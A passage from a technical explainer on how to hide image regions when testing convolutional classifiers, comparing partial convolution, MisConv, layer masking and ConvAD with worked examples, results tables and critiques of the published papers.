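where s is the number of visible positions in the k × k window and b is the bias, which is not scaled. If s is zero, the output is zero.

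For a 3×3 window with its left column hidden, k²/s is 9/6, or 1.5. The next table compares the options in this window, without biases, for two patches. The flat patch has the value 6 everywhere. The sloping patch has columns of 4, 6 and 8, so the 4s are hidden.

| Hidden column | Averaging kernel, flat patch | Edge kernel, flat patch | Edge kernel, sloping patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 6 | 0 | 12 |
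| Zeros | 4 | 18 | 24 |
| Partial convolution | 6 | 27 | 36 |
| Neighbour padding | 6 | 0 | 6 |

On a flat patch, partial convolution exactly corrects the output of the averaging kernel but increases the error of the edge kernel. It scales up the output as if the hidden inputs would have contributed in proportion to the visible ones. In the edge kernel, the hidden inputs would have cancelled the visible ones. Neighbour padding gives the correct output for both kernels on a flat patch, but it flattens a slope and so halves the edge kernel's response to it.

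Balasubramanian and Feizi tried partial convolution in an ordinary ResNet-50. They hid 16 × 16 patches in random order and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of patches hidden, where a larger area means accuracy held up better. Partial convolution scored 0.192, close to black-out's 0.181 and below grey-out's 0.240. Layer masking scored 0.577. They argue that partial convolution does poorly because scaling up gives edge windows extra weight, which worsens the false edges. A finished classifier can't compensate for this the way an inpainting network can learn to during training.

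Evidence from image borders supports this explanation. *Partial Convolution based Padding* ran ResNet-50 networks that had been trained with zero padding, using partial convolution at the borders instead. Their accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1 to 59.8 per cent, although the change directly altered only windows that overlap the padding. Networks trained with partial convolution and run with zero padding lost only 0.7 points.

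Partial convolution can do worse than plain zeros even when the network is trained with it. *MisConv* (Przewięźlikowski, Śmieja and colleagues, 2022) trained and tested small classifiers on images with a quarter of the area missing. On CIFAR-10, partial convolution reached 52.2 per cent accuracy, against 70.9 for plain zeros. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, it reached 37.6 against 67.9. Partial convolution was slightly ahead only on handwritten digits, with 92.0 against 91.0. These figures come from a paper promoting a rival method, but they suggest that the lack of suitable training only partly explains the poor result in ResNet-50.

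### Averaging over plausible contents

In the rival method, MisConv, a separate model uses the visible pixels to estimate a probability distribution for the missing ones, either a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. The first layer then outputs its average activation over this distribution, which a formula gives without sampling.

For the convolution alone, this is the same as filling the hole with the average content, because a convolution is linear. The ReLU makes the difference. Suppose that the plausible contents would give a unit values of −2 and 2 with equal probability before the ReLU. The average is 0, and a ReLU applied to the average gives 0. But the ReLU turns the two cases into 0 and 2, so the average activation is 1. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average activation is

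½ [m + σ√(2/π) exp(−m²/2σ²) + m erf(m/(σ√2))]

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the area under a bell curve. With m = 0 and σ = 1 this gives 0.399. (The version printed in the paper gives about 0.1, apparently because of a misprint in the second term.)

The first layer outputs ordinary numbers, so the rest of the network runs unchanged, without a mask. In the tests just described, MisConv reached 72.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 75.7 per cent on SVHN, both higher than filling the hidden values with zeros.

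Those classifiers had been trained on incomplete images, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a finished network. When used to test influence, the method can also put back what the mask was meant to remove, as generative inpainting can. Neighbour padding makes a much cruder guess, but it extends only the values next to the hole.

### The ablation study on ResNet-50

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed some parts of layer masking and repeated the measurement to find out which parts matter. The figures below are for a standard ResNet-50 in 2022. Each is the area under the accuracy curve, averaged over different ways of dividing the image into segments and different orders of hiding them. They aren't comparable with the partial convolution figure of 0.192, which is for random square patches only.

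| Method | Area under accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Black-out | 0.388 |
| Grey-out | 0.440 |
| Layer masking with zeros at the edge | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
| Layer masking in all layers, with neighbour padding | 0.560 |

The full method improves on grey-out by 0.12. Propagating the mask through every layer with zeros at the edge accounts for only 0.01 of that, and neighbour padding adds the other 0.11. The methods rank in the same order by the share of predictions that stay unchanged. In this network, propagating the mask helped little without a good way to fill the edge.

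It is harder to tell from these figures how much neighbour padding achieves without propagation. Masking only the first two residual blocks gives more than half of the improvement over grey-out. The paper describes this as half of the layers, so the two "blocks" are probably two of the network's four stages. A variant that masks only the first convolution and its batch normalisation and ReLU would come closest to an answer. The paper lists this variant, but its table gives no result for it.

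### Global averages

Global average pooling counts the hidden units as zeros, which pulls the average down, so dividing the result by the visible share is the right correction. The same correction is wrong for an edge detector.

In the final 7 × 7 grid from the earlier example, layer masking hides 16 of the 49 units. If a channel has the value 3 at each of the 33 kept units, its average over the whole grid is 99/49, or about 2.02. Dividing this average by the share of units kept, 33/49 or about 0.67, restores the value of 3.

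Without the division, every channel shrinks by a third, and so do the class scores, apart from their biases. If two classes have scores of 6 and 4, the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the first class 88 per cent. After the shrinkage, the scores are 4.04 and 2.69, and the probability falls to 79 per cent. A tester could easily mistake this drop for the influence of the hidden region, although it reflects only the region's size. Layer masking includes the division, but the published pseudocode for ConvAD does not.

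Some networks also use global averages in their middle layers. A squeeze-and-excitation block, found in EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, averages each channel over all positions, passes the averages through two small layers to get one multiplier per channel, and multiplies each channel by its multiplier. An error in the averages therefore reaches every visible position, however far from the hole.

The error is also no longer a simple shrinkage, so a later division can't undo it. As a simplified example, let the multiplier be 1/(1 + e^(2 − a)), where a is the channel's average. The correct average of 3 gives a multiplier of 0.73, and the uncorrected 2.02 gives 0.50. The channel's visible values are then 1.5 instead of 2.2. Layer masking avoids this by dividing the average inside each such block by the kept share in that layer's mask.

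## Layer masking and its tests on ImageNet classifiers

Layer masking combines the max-pooled mask and neighbour padding in one forward pass. Every layer takes a pair, the activations x and the mask m, and returns a new pair. Balasubramanian and Feizi define four cases:

| Operation | New activations | New mask |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution or pooling g | g(pad(x, m)) | max pool of m, with g's kernel size and stride |
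| ReLU or batch normalisation g | g(x · m) | m |
| Residual addition | (x₁ + x₂) · m₁ · m₂ | m₁ · m₂ |
| Global average pooling | mean(x · m) / mean(m) | none |

The dot multiplies position by position, and pad(x, m) clears the hidden values and fills the edge of the hole from its neighbours. The final classification layer runs as usual. All the weights come from the original network, so no training is needed. If the mask is all ones, each row reduces to the ordinary operation and the output should not change, although Chanchal and colleagues report cases where it did.

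### Removing segments in three orders

In the main experiment, from 2022, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid more and more of each ImageNet photograph and tracked how quickly ResNet-50's predictions deteriorated. They divided the photographs into about 200 segments in three ways. One was a grid of 196 square patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. The other two used the algorithms SLIC and quickshift, which group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into irregular "superpixels". They hid the segments in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, judging salience from existing maps of how much each pixel matters to the class.

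The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of segments hidden.

| Segments and order | Black-out | Grey-out | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Patches, most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Patches, least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| SLIC, random | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| SLIC, most salient first | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.294 |
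| SLIC, least salient first | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.756 |
| Quickshift, random | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| Quickshift, most salient first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 |
| Quickshift, least salient first | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.806 |

Layer masking has the largest area in every row. With random patches, it keeps accuracy above 70 per cent when half the image is hidden.

A larger area does not always mean better masking, though. When the most salient segments are masked first, accuracy should fall quickly because the network is losing the object. The rows in which the least salient segments are masked first are easier to interpret. Those segments matter little, so most of the early loss of accuracy must come from how they were masked.

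Hiding the most salient patches first should do more harm than hiding patches at random. It does with layer masking, but with black-out and grey-out the random order does more harm, so loss of content can't be the main cause. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the harm to the resemblance to a crossword seen in the flatworm example, which is weaker for salient patches because they tend to lie together. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches across many images, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated on "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The reversal doesn't occur when superpixels are hidden instead of patches, which fits an explanation based on the regular grid.

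Layer masking also spreads predictions more evenly across classes than black-out or grey-out does. Class entropy, which rises as predictions spread more evenly, averages 2.57 for random patches with black-out, 3.29 with grey-out and 5.65 with layer masking. If the logarithms are natural, 2.57 corresponds to an even spread over about 13 classes, and 5.65 to one over about 285.

Scattered patches also create far more false edges. With half of the 196 patches hidden at random, about 183 patch sides separate a hidden patch from a visible one. A single block of 10 × 10 patches hides about the same area but has only 40 such sides.

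For the same reason, the propagated mask has less effect in this experiment than one might expect. Under the earlier rules for ResNet-50, hiding half of the patches at random leaves only about a sixth of the units masked in conv2_x, and about 6 of the 49 units in the final grid. Nearly all the other units count as visible, and many of them are mixed. This may be why neighbour padding accounted for most of the improvement in the ablation study.

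Four other convolutional networks gave similar results for random patches. Layer masking scored 0.609 on Wide ResNet-50, 0.477 on DenseNet, 0.472 on SqueezeNet and 0.449 on AlexNet, while grey-out scored between 0.154 and 0.288. On DenseNet, however, layer masking had almost no advantage with superpixels, and both methods scored 0.456 for quickshift segments in random order.

### Hiding an object without revealing it

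A mask cut exactly around an object has an outline related to the object's class, unlike the patches in the first experiment. To measure how much a network uses this outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly and masked the object exactly, using hand-checked outlines from the Pixel ImageNet dataset. They then cut the mask into four quadrants of 112 × 112 pixels, swapped diagonally opposite quadrants, and measured accuracy again. The rearranged mask hides the same amount of the image with the same fill, but has no recognisable outline.

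It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. A little algebra shows why the size of the rise is informative. Let C be the accuracy the network can reach from the surroundings alone, V its accuracy when parts of the object are visible too, b the damage done by the fill, and s the gain from a recognisable outline. The accuracy is C + s − b with the object mask and V − b with the broken one, and the difference is

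V − C − s

V and C are the same for all masking methods, so the method with the largest difference benefits least from the outline. Layer masking had the largest difference on average.

The term b cancels only if the fill does equal damage in both cases, which fails when accuracy is close to zero. Suppose C is 20 points, b is 30 and the outline gives no help. Accuracy with the object hidden stops at 0 instead of −10, so the difference is 10 points too small, just as if the outline had helped. But this can't explain the whole result, because layer masking had the highest accuracy with broken masks and the lowest with object masks. If black and grey only did damage, their accuracy should have been lower than layer masking's in both cases. The black or grey silhouette must have helped the network name the missing object.

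Results for individual classes suggest that the network can recognise an object from its filled-in shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, the rise in accuracy was much smaller with black-out and grey-out than with layer masking. Both objects have distinctive outlines, and their usual colours are close to the fill, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses therefore leaves a shape that looks much like sunglasses. A tester who sees the network still classify the image as sunglasses would wrongly conclude that the face was enough, and so overestimate how much the network uses the surroundings.

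The error is in the opposite direction for the prairie grouse, a brown bird. Under black-out, ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse", a related class. Accuracy fell further than removing the bird alone would explain, which would lead a tester to underestimate how much the model uses the surroundings. Bee eaters, which are colourful birds, were similarly classified as kites and vultures.

Balasubramanian and Feizi picked these examples, which mix colour with shape, because the methods differed most on them. The experiment supports the claim that this ResNet-50's predictions depended less on the mask's shape under layer masking than under the two alternatives. It does not support their stronger conclusion that layer masking does not depend on the mask's shape at all.

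Research on how to evaluate explanations has run into the same leak. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask's shape alone can give away the class. It splits the information that a masked image x′ carries about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I(C; M) is the mutual information between class and mask, or how much the mask alone reveals about the class. The term before it is the information in the visible content, which is what the tester wants. The last term subtracts whatever the mask reveals about the class beyond what the masked image shows.

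Swapping the quadrants of a mask does not change I(C; M), because the swap is reversible. The broken mask works only because an ordinary network has learned to recognise sunglasses but not sunglasses in four rearranged pieces. A network trained on broken masks could learn to use them.

### Explanations from LIME

Masking is also a component of other tools. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which gives each segment of an image a score for its importance to a prediction. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the standard version for images:

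1. Divide the image into segments.
2. Make many copies (1,000 by default), hiding each segment in each copy with probability one half.
3. Record the network's score for the chosen class on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible segments. Each segment's coefficient is its importance.

The fit minimises

Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β · zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where yᵢ is the network's score on copy i, zᵢ lists its segments as 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden), β holds the coefficients, and λ penalises large ones. The weight πᵢ is larger for copies closer to the original. It is about 0.98 for a copy with a tenth of its segments hidden and 0.50 for one with half of them hidden. But with 200 segments, about 95 per cent of the copies have between 43 and 57 per cent hidden, so nearly complete images hardly ever occur.

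Garreau and Mardaoui show that, if all copies have equal weight, a segment's coefficient approaches the average score when the segment is visible minus the average when it is hidden. LIME therefore measures each segment's effect in images that are already half hidden at random, and a standard ResNet-50 handles such images badly when the hidden parts are blacked out or greyed out.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The segments that LIME ranked highest under different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. Hiding these segments changed the network's predictions no faster than hiding random ones.

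Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME on 512 images with each of their three masking methods, using 500 copies per image, and scored the explanations in three ways. Top-20 ablation accuracy is the network's accuracy after the 20 highest-scoring segments have been painted grey, so lower is better. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between the LIME scores and the object's true outline, where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0. Jaccard similarity is the area shared by the top 20 segments and the object, divided by the area that they cover together. These are the results for square patches:

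| Masking used in LIME | Top-20 ablation accuracy | Alignment | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-out | 0.701 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Grey-out | 0.609 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 | 0.186 |

The black-out explanations score close to chance. Twenty patches cover about a tenth of the image, so if an object fills 40 per cent of it, 20 random patches would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09. Even a perfect choice of 20 patches would reach only 0.26. With superpixels, layer masking also came first on all three measures, but by smaller margins.

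The ablation test paints segments grey, so it has the bias that layer masking is meant to avoid. That probably doesn't explain layer masking's lead on this network. Testing with grey should favour LIME with grey-out, whose scores also come from grey-painted images. And if scattered grey squares caused most of the damage regardless of what they covered, the nearly random black-out ranking should also have done well, but it did worst.

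The two other measures don't involve painting parts of the image grey, but they are valid only if the network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation will highlight the water and score badly.

Results on 200 images with other networks are more mixed. On EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, layer masking did better on alignment and Jaccard similarity but worse than grey-out on ablation accuracy (for patches, 0.688 against 0.646 on EfficientNet and 0.656 against 0.526 on MobileNet-v3). The paper describes layer masking as the best on every measure for DenseNet, but its table shows grey-out slightly ahead on ablation accuracy with both kinds of superpixel.

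### Do the effects of patches add up?

LIME's linear model would be exact if the effects of separate regions simply added up. For two masks m₁ and m₂ with no visible pixels in common, this means

f(x, m₁ + m₂) = f(x, m₁) + f(x, m₂)

No masking method can achieve this exactly in a network that combines information across regions. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured how close each method came. They divided images into square patches, ran the network with one patch visible at a time and added up the resulting feature vectors. They then computed the cosine similarity between this sum and the features of the whole image.

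| Patch width in pixels | Black-out | Grey-out | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.798 | 0.828 | 0.949 |
| 56 | 0.512 | 0.584 | 0.831 |
| 32 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.709 |
| 16 | 0.385 | 0.437 | 0.649 |

The baselines' figures are low because an image with one visible patch out of 196 is almost entirely black or grey. Adding up 196 such results also adds up 196 copies of the network's response to the fill.

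A linear explanation fits better when additivity is high, but it may still be wrong. If a network recognises a face only when eyes and mouth appear together, their effects should not add up, and a masking method that made them add up would be misleading. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors. The paper reports that under layer masking the length grows in proportion to the visible area. This is surprising because the division in global average pooling is supposed to keep the length roughly constant. The test may have left out this division.

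In PyTorch's ResNet-50, the final mask doesn't depend on any pixels to the right of pixel column 197 or below pixel row 197, counting from 0. The last column and row of the grid start at pixel 208, so if the only visible patch lies in either of them, no unit of the final mask stays visible and the formula divides zero by zero.

Layer masking did better in a related test. Balasubramanian and Feizi shrank pairs of photographs, hid everything around them and compared their features. As the photographs got smaller, the similarity between each pair's features changed much less under layer masking than under black-out or grey-out.

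### Networks trained on partly hidden images

Layer masking loses its advantage on networks whose training included grey areas. These are the areas under the accuracy curve for random patches:

| Network | Black-out | Grey-out | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50, augmented training | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |
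| MobileNet-v3 | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |

On the last three networks, grey-out also beats layer masking for every other combination of segments and order. This matters in practice because such training has long been common.

With random patches, the mask contains no information about the class, so grey-out's lead can't come from a leaked outline. Both methods leave the same pixels visible, so the accuracy that layer masking loses relative to grey-out must come from layer masking itself, presumably because its padded and cleared activations are unfamiliar to the network. Layer masking therefore has a missingness bias of its own, which is larger than grey-out's on these three networks.

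Training seems to have removed only part of the original bias. On EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, grey patches do little harm but black ones still do severe harm, which suggests that these networks mainly learned to ignore one colour. The augmented ResNet-50's score for black patches, by contrast, rose from 0.181 to 0.651, so it must have learned something more general about missing squares. Even on this network, blacking out superpixels in random order did worse than layer masking.

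Grey areas are probably not the whole reason. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite a training procedure from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021). Its three main recipes combine random distortions with Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one image over another. CutMix therefore trains a network on many objects partly covered by a rectangle that is neither black nor grey. The recipes also change the loss function and the optimiser, and the longest raises ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1 per cent, for PyTorch's standard version, to 80.4. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of grey areas from the effects of the other changes in training.

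In a cleaner test, Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random and left the other training settings alone. Hiding patches then changed far fewer predictions, and LIME's rankings clearly beat random ones. So training this way can remove most of the bias caused by hiding random patches.

Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the broken-mask test on the augmented ResNet-50. Black-out and grey-out matched or exceeded layer masking in accuracy on average, but accuracy still rose slightly more from object mask to broken mask with layer masking. For sunglasses and megaliths, the network still seemed to use the object's outline under black-out and grey-out. For crates and pizzas, whose masks cover most of the picture and have uninformative shapes, grey-out worked best once the broken mask exposed part of the object.

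The averages differ only a little, so this is modest evidence, but there is good reason to expect the result. Training on images with random rectangles missing makes a network less sensitive to missing rectangles, but it doesn't stop the network from recognising the silhouette of sunglasses, which is useful for classifying ordinary photographs. The evidence suggests that training removed the colour part of the bias in the augmented ResNet-50 and some, but not all, of the shape part.

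Training on masks that do follow the object could make the problem worse. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) discusses tests that hide the pixels an explanation marks as important and then retrain the network on the resulting images. The retrained network can learn to predict the class from the mask. A common remedy, called ROAD, fills the holes with noisy interpolated values to make the mask harder to detect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD to guard against the mask revealing the class. However, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAD scores remain sensitive to the mask's geometry.

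Retraining also produces a different network. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that explanations of the new network may not apply to the original, which is a serious problem if the original is the one in use.

In 2026, Sridhar and colleagues proposed a correction that takes less computation and does not change the network. They fit a linear transform of its class scores, Wz + b, so that predictions on masked images match those on the clean originals. Across their medical datasets, the transform consistently reduced the skew in class frequencies and often matched or outperformed retraining. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. Their vision experiments cover medical images and transformers, but not layer masking or convolutional networks. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full transform would have about a million parameters. Because they fit it on randomly chosen patches, it also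 cannot learn to correct for the information that an object-shaped hole reveals.

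## Activation-Deactivation and ConvAD

Activation-Deactivation (AD) carries a mask through the network as layer masking does, but it only switches units off. It omits neighbour padding, which accounted for most of layer masking's improvement in the ablation study. Chanchal and colleagues present AD as a general framework for neural networks, with a separate algorithm for each type of architecture. They provide one algorithm, ConvAD, for convolutional networks. ConvAD needs access to a network's internal layers but no retraining.

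### Positions, shares and checkpoints

The framework uses a position function to list the positions in the previous layer that the unit at (a, b) depends on. For a 3 × 3 convolution, these are the nine positions in the window. A second function, Φ, averages the mask over those positions, so the threshold rule from earlier applies to any layer whose input positions one can list.

Deactivation itself happens at checkpoints, where the network multiplies its values by the current mask:

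O = N(z) ⊙ M′

Here z is a layer's input, N(z) is its ordinary output, M′ is the updated mask, and ⊙ multiplies position by position.

A network doesn't need a checkpoint after every layer, because values at hidden positions can't affect visible ones until a layer mixes positions. ConvAD therefore clears these values just before each convolution. If another operation between two convolutions changes the size of the array, as pooling does, ConvAD also clears them just before and just after that operation. The shift in batch normalisation could put a large number at a hidden position, and without the checkpoint before pooling, max pooling could pass that number on to a visible unit.

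### ConvAD on a row of seven pixels

The published pseudocode goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Run the layer on the current values.
2. If the layer is a convolution or changes the size of the array, compute each unit's share of unmasked inputs and compare it with τ to get the new mask.
3. If there is a checkpoint here, multiply the values by the new mask.

The example network has two convolutions with a ReLU between them. Each convolution has the kernel 1 1 1, a bias of 1 and one zero of padding at each end, and τ is 0. The image is a row of seven pixels, 1 2 1 9 9 9 9, with the four 9s hidden. The third column shows the results of following the pseudocode as printed. The last column shows the results when the hidden pixels are set to zero before the first convolution.

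| Step | Mask | Pseudocode as printed | Image cleared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1110000 | 1 2 1 9 9 9 9 | 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 |
| First convolution | 1111000 | 4 5 13 20 28 28 19 | 4 5 4 2 1 1 1 |
| ReLU, then checkpoint | 1111000 | 4 5 13 20 0 0 0 | 4 5 4 2 0 0 0 |
| Second convolution | 1111100 | 10 23 39 34 21 1 1 | 10 14 12 7 3 1 1 |
| Checkpoint | 1111100 | 10 23 39 34 21 0 0 | 10 14 12 7 3 0 0 |

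The two columns differ because the pseudocode starts from the unmasked image and first applies the mask after the first convolution. By then the third and fourth units already contain hidden 9s, and both units stay active. Changing the hidden pixels to 5s would change the output, so the method would fail the basic requirement that hidden content must not affect the output.

The formal definition of AD suggests that the image itself should be masked, because the first checkpoint uses the original mask, which has the size of the image. The pseudocode probably omits this step by mistake, but anyone who implemented it literally would get a serious leak. In ResNet-50, whose first kernel is 7 pixels wide, the active units around a hidden central square of 112 × 112 pixels would take in about 19 per cent of the hidden pixels. Around a single hidden 16 × 16 patch, they would take in 90 per cent.

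Clearing the image first stops this leak, but it also brings back a fill colour. In a network that subtracts the average colour from its input, zero represents that colour, so the first convolution receives an ordinary greyed-out image. ConvAD therefore differs from grey-out only from the first internal checkpoint onwards.

### The theorem about fully visible images

Chanchal and colleagues prove that adding ConvAD to a network does not change its output when the mask is all ones. If N is the original network, N′ the modified one and b₁ the all-ones mask, then N(x) = N′(x, b₁) for every image x. This holds because, at every checkpoint, averaging ones over a window gives 1, so the unit stays active and multiplying its value by 1 leaves it unchanged.

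The calculation assumes that every window lies inside the array. If the padding counts as hidden, the corner unit of a 3 × 3 convolution has a share of 4/9, so the equality fails when τ is 4/9 or more. In ResNet-50's first layer, it fails when τ is 16/49 (about 0.33) or more, because a 7 × 7 window centred on the corner pixel has only 16 of its 49 positions inside the image. When τ is 6/9 or more, a 3 × 3 convolution switches off the whole border of a fully visible image, and each further 3 × 3 convolution switches off another ring. The theorem still holds if the padding counts as visible, which the paper permits, or if τ is 0.

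The theorem also proves less than the October 2025 abstract suggested. Chanchal and colleagues wrote there that ConvAD "does not change the decision-making process of the network", but the theorem establishes this only when no part of the input is hidden, and ConvAD is not needed in that case. The revised abstract omits the sentence.

According to Chanchal and colleagues, layer masking lacks this guarantee and can change a network's output even for a fully visible image. That can't happen under the equations Balasubramanian and Feizi published, because each rule reduces to the ordinary operation when the mask is all ones.

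If the outputs did disagree, the cause must be in an implementation, not in the method. For example, the code may continue neighbour padding past the image border, replacing the zeros that the network had there during training. Such a fault would lower layer masking's scores in all the experiments below.

### Leakage

Chanchal and colleagues list leakage as a conceptual limitation of ConvAD. A mixed unit combines visible and hidden inputs in one number, and no threshold can separate them. They describe this mixing at the edge of a hole, at the image border (where windows include padding), and under scattered masks, whose holes may overlap with nearly every window.

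Scattered masks are the worst case. If each pixel is hidden independently with probability one half, a 3 × 3 window is entirely hidden with probability 1/512 and entirely visible with the same probability. After one layer, 99.6 per cent of the units are mixed, and at τ = 0 ConvAD switches off only one in 512.

If the hidden content is not cleared from the image first, it leaks into later layers. Clearing it prevents this, but the outline of the hole still leaks through as zeros next to real values. Raising τ removes some of the units that mix hidden and visible areas, along with the visible content in them.

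### What differs from layer masking when τ is 0

All the experiments use τ = 0. By the paper's definition, this is ConvAD's most lenient setting, because it deactivates only units whose inputs are all hidden. The paper instead calls it the strictest setting and says it was chosen to put ConvAD at a disadvantage.

At this setting, a single convolution updates the mask exactly as in layer masking. The methods differ only in that ConvAD leaves zeros at the edge of the hole, carries a single mask through residual additions, and doesn't divide the global average by the share of units kept.

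The treatment of residual additions matters most when little of the image is visible, as is usual in the experiments. The table gives the width of the active region in PyTorch's ResNet-50 when only the central 72 × 72 pixels of a 224 × 224 image are visible, about a tenth of its area. The widths are derived from the layer settings, as in the earlier example. Those for ConvAD are based on the assumption that the mask follows the branch with the convolutions.

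| After | Grid width | ConvAD, τ = 0 | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 56 | 21 | 21 |
| conv2_x | 56 | 27 | 21 |
| conv3_x | 28 | 21 | 11 |
| conv4_x, block 3 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| conv5_x | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Layer masking bases its prediction on 4 of the 49 final units, while ConvAD uses all 49. ConvAD's last six blocks run without masking, even though nine tenths of the image is hidden. The missing division in global average pooling makes no difference here because the final mask is all ones. So for small visible regions, ConvAD at τ = 0 amounts to greying out the image and clearing the hidden units again only in the earlier layers.

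### Searching for minimal sufficient pixel sets

Chanchal and colleagues test masking methods by the pixel sets they lead to. A sufficient pixel set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient, so an image can have many minimal sufficient sets, and they can differ greatly in size.

The experiments find these sets with ReX, a tool that needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. ReX draws on the theory of actual causation, in which a group of pixels is a cause of the classification if changing the whole group would change the class but changing only part of it would not. Each pixel in a group of 20 then has a responsibility of 1/20. ReX approximates the responsibility of every pixel and extracts a sufficient set from the resulting map. The sets are only approximately minimal, but *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), which describes the tool, argues that they are so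 small that reducing them further would be meaningless.

Chanchal and colleagues also tried two other tools, LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scores image regions using gradients at one of the network's layers. Neither tool produces pixel sets, so the researchers passed the scores to ReX's extraction step. Because Grad-CAM hides nothing when it computes its scores, the choice of masking method should affect its results only during extraction.

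The three networks were ResNet-50 (2015), RegNetY-12GF (2020) and EfficientNet-V2 (2021). The images were 150 random samples from each of three datasets: ImageNet, its newer test set ImageNet-v2, and PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs of common objects. The experiments compared ConvAD with four constant fill values (Min, Max, Avg and Zero), layer masking, and an ablated version of layer masking, probably the one with zeros instead of neighbour padding.

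A confidence threshold γ sets the fraction of the original confidence that a pixel set must preserve. If the network's confidence in the class is 80 per cent for the whole photograph and γ is 0.9, the set alone must reach 72 per cent. The experiments used six values of γ from 0 to 0.9.

### Pasting the sets onto other backgrounds

A set that is sufficient only because of its fill value should no longer be sufficient on a different background. To measure this, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each set onto 100 solid-coloured images and onto 100 photographs of other classes from the same dataset. Robustness is the share of backgrounds on which the network still predicts the set's class.

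On solid colours, ConvAD's sets were usually the most robust, with the clearest lead on RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2. No fill value was consistently second best. On RegNetY, Min and Max gave similar results for the two ImageNet samples, but Zero seemed best for PASCAL VOC. This is a practical argument for ConvAD, because anyone using a constant fill would have to find the right one for every network and dataset. The paper puts ConvAD's average advantage in robustness at 30 to 40 per cent.

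Robustness was much lower for every method on photographic backgrounds. At γ = 0.9, ConvAD's sets kept their class on only about 20 per cent of these backgrounds, even though the sets were sufficient in the formal sense. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a plain colour barely favours any class, so a small fragment can determine the network's output. A photograph already favours some class, and the fragment has to outweigh it.

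ConvAD's sets also transferred up to 22 per cent better between networks, meaning that a set found with one network more often received the same class from another. ConvAD roughly matched the best of the other methods on redundancy, which concerns pixels that a set doesn't need.

### Larger sets are easier to transplant

ConvAD's sets are usually larger, which confounds these results. The next table gives the average percentage of the image that a set covers for ReX at γ = 0.9.

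| Network and dataset | ConvAD | The four constant fills |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.8 | 11.0 to 21.8 |
| RegNetY-12GF, ImageNet | 15.9 | 6.3 to 10.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2, ImageNet | 26.2 | 17.3 to 18.4 |
| ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC | 8.4 | 4.5 to 13.3 |
| RegNetY-12GF, PASCAL VOC | 17.9 | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| EfficientNet-V2, PASCAL VOC | 12.7 | 5.7 to 7.4 |

In the first row, 11.0 is the value for Zero. The October 2025 version lists it under Max because some of the fills' labels were swapped. Pasting a set from ConvAD onto a new background replaces more than twice as much of that background as pasting one from Zero. One would expect the larger set to keep its class more often, even if the two masking methods were equally good. ConvAD's lead was also clearest on RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, where its sets were larger than those of all four fills, which is consistent with set size being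 a confounder.

Set size can't fully explain the differences in robustness, though. Chanchal and colleagues report that ConvAD's sets were far more robust than layer masking's on RegNetY, but ConvAD's sets on this network were not consistently larger. With ReX on PASCAL VOC, layer masking's sets covered 21.8 per cent of the image and ConvAD's covered 17.9. With LIME on ImageNet-v2, the two methods' sets were almost equal in size, at 14.2 and 14.1 per cent.

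The comparison with constant fills remains unresolved. A fairer test would take the same number of pixels from each method's ranking and compare robustness. Failing that, one could add random pixels from the same photograph to the smaller sets until the areas match, to see how much of the advantage comes from area alone.

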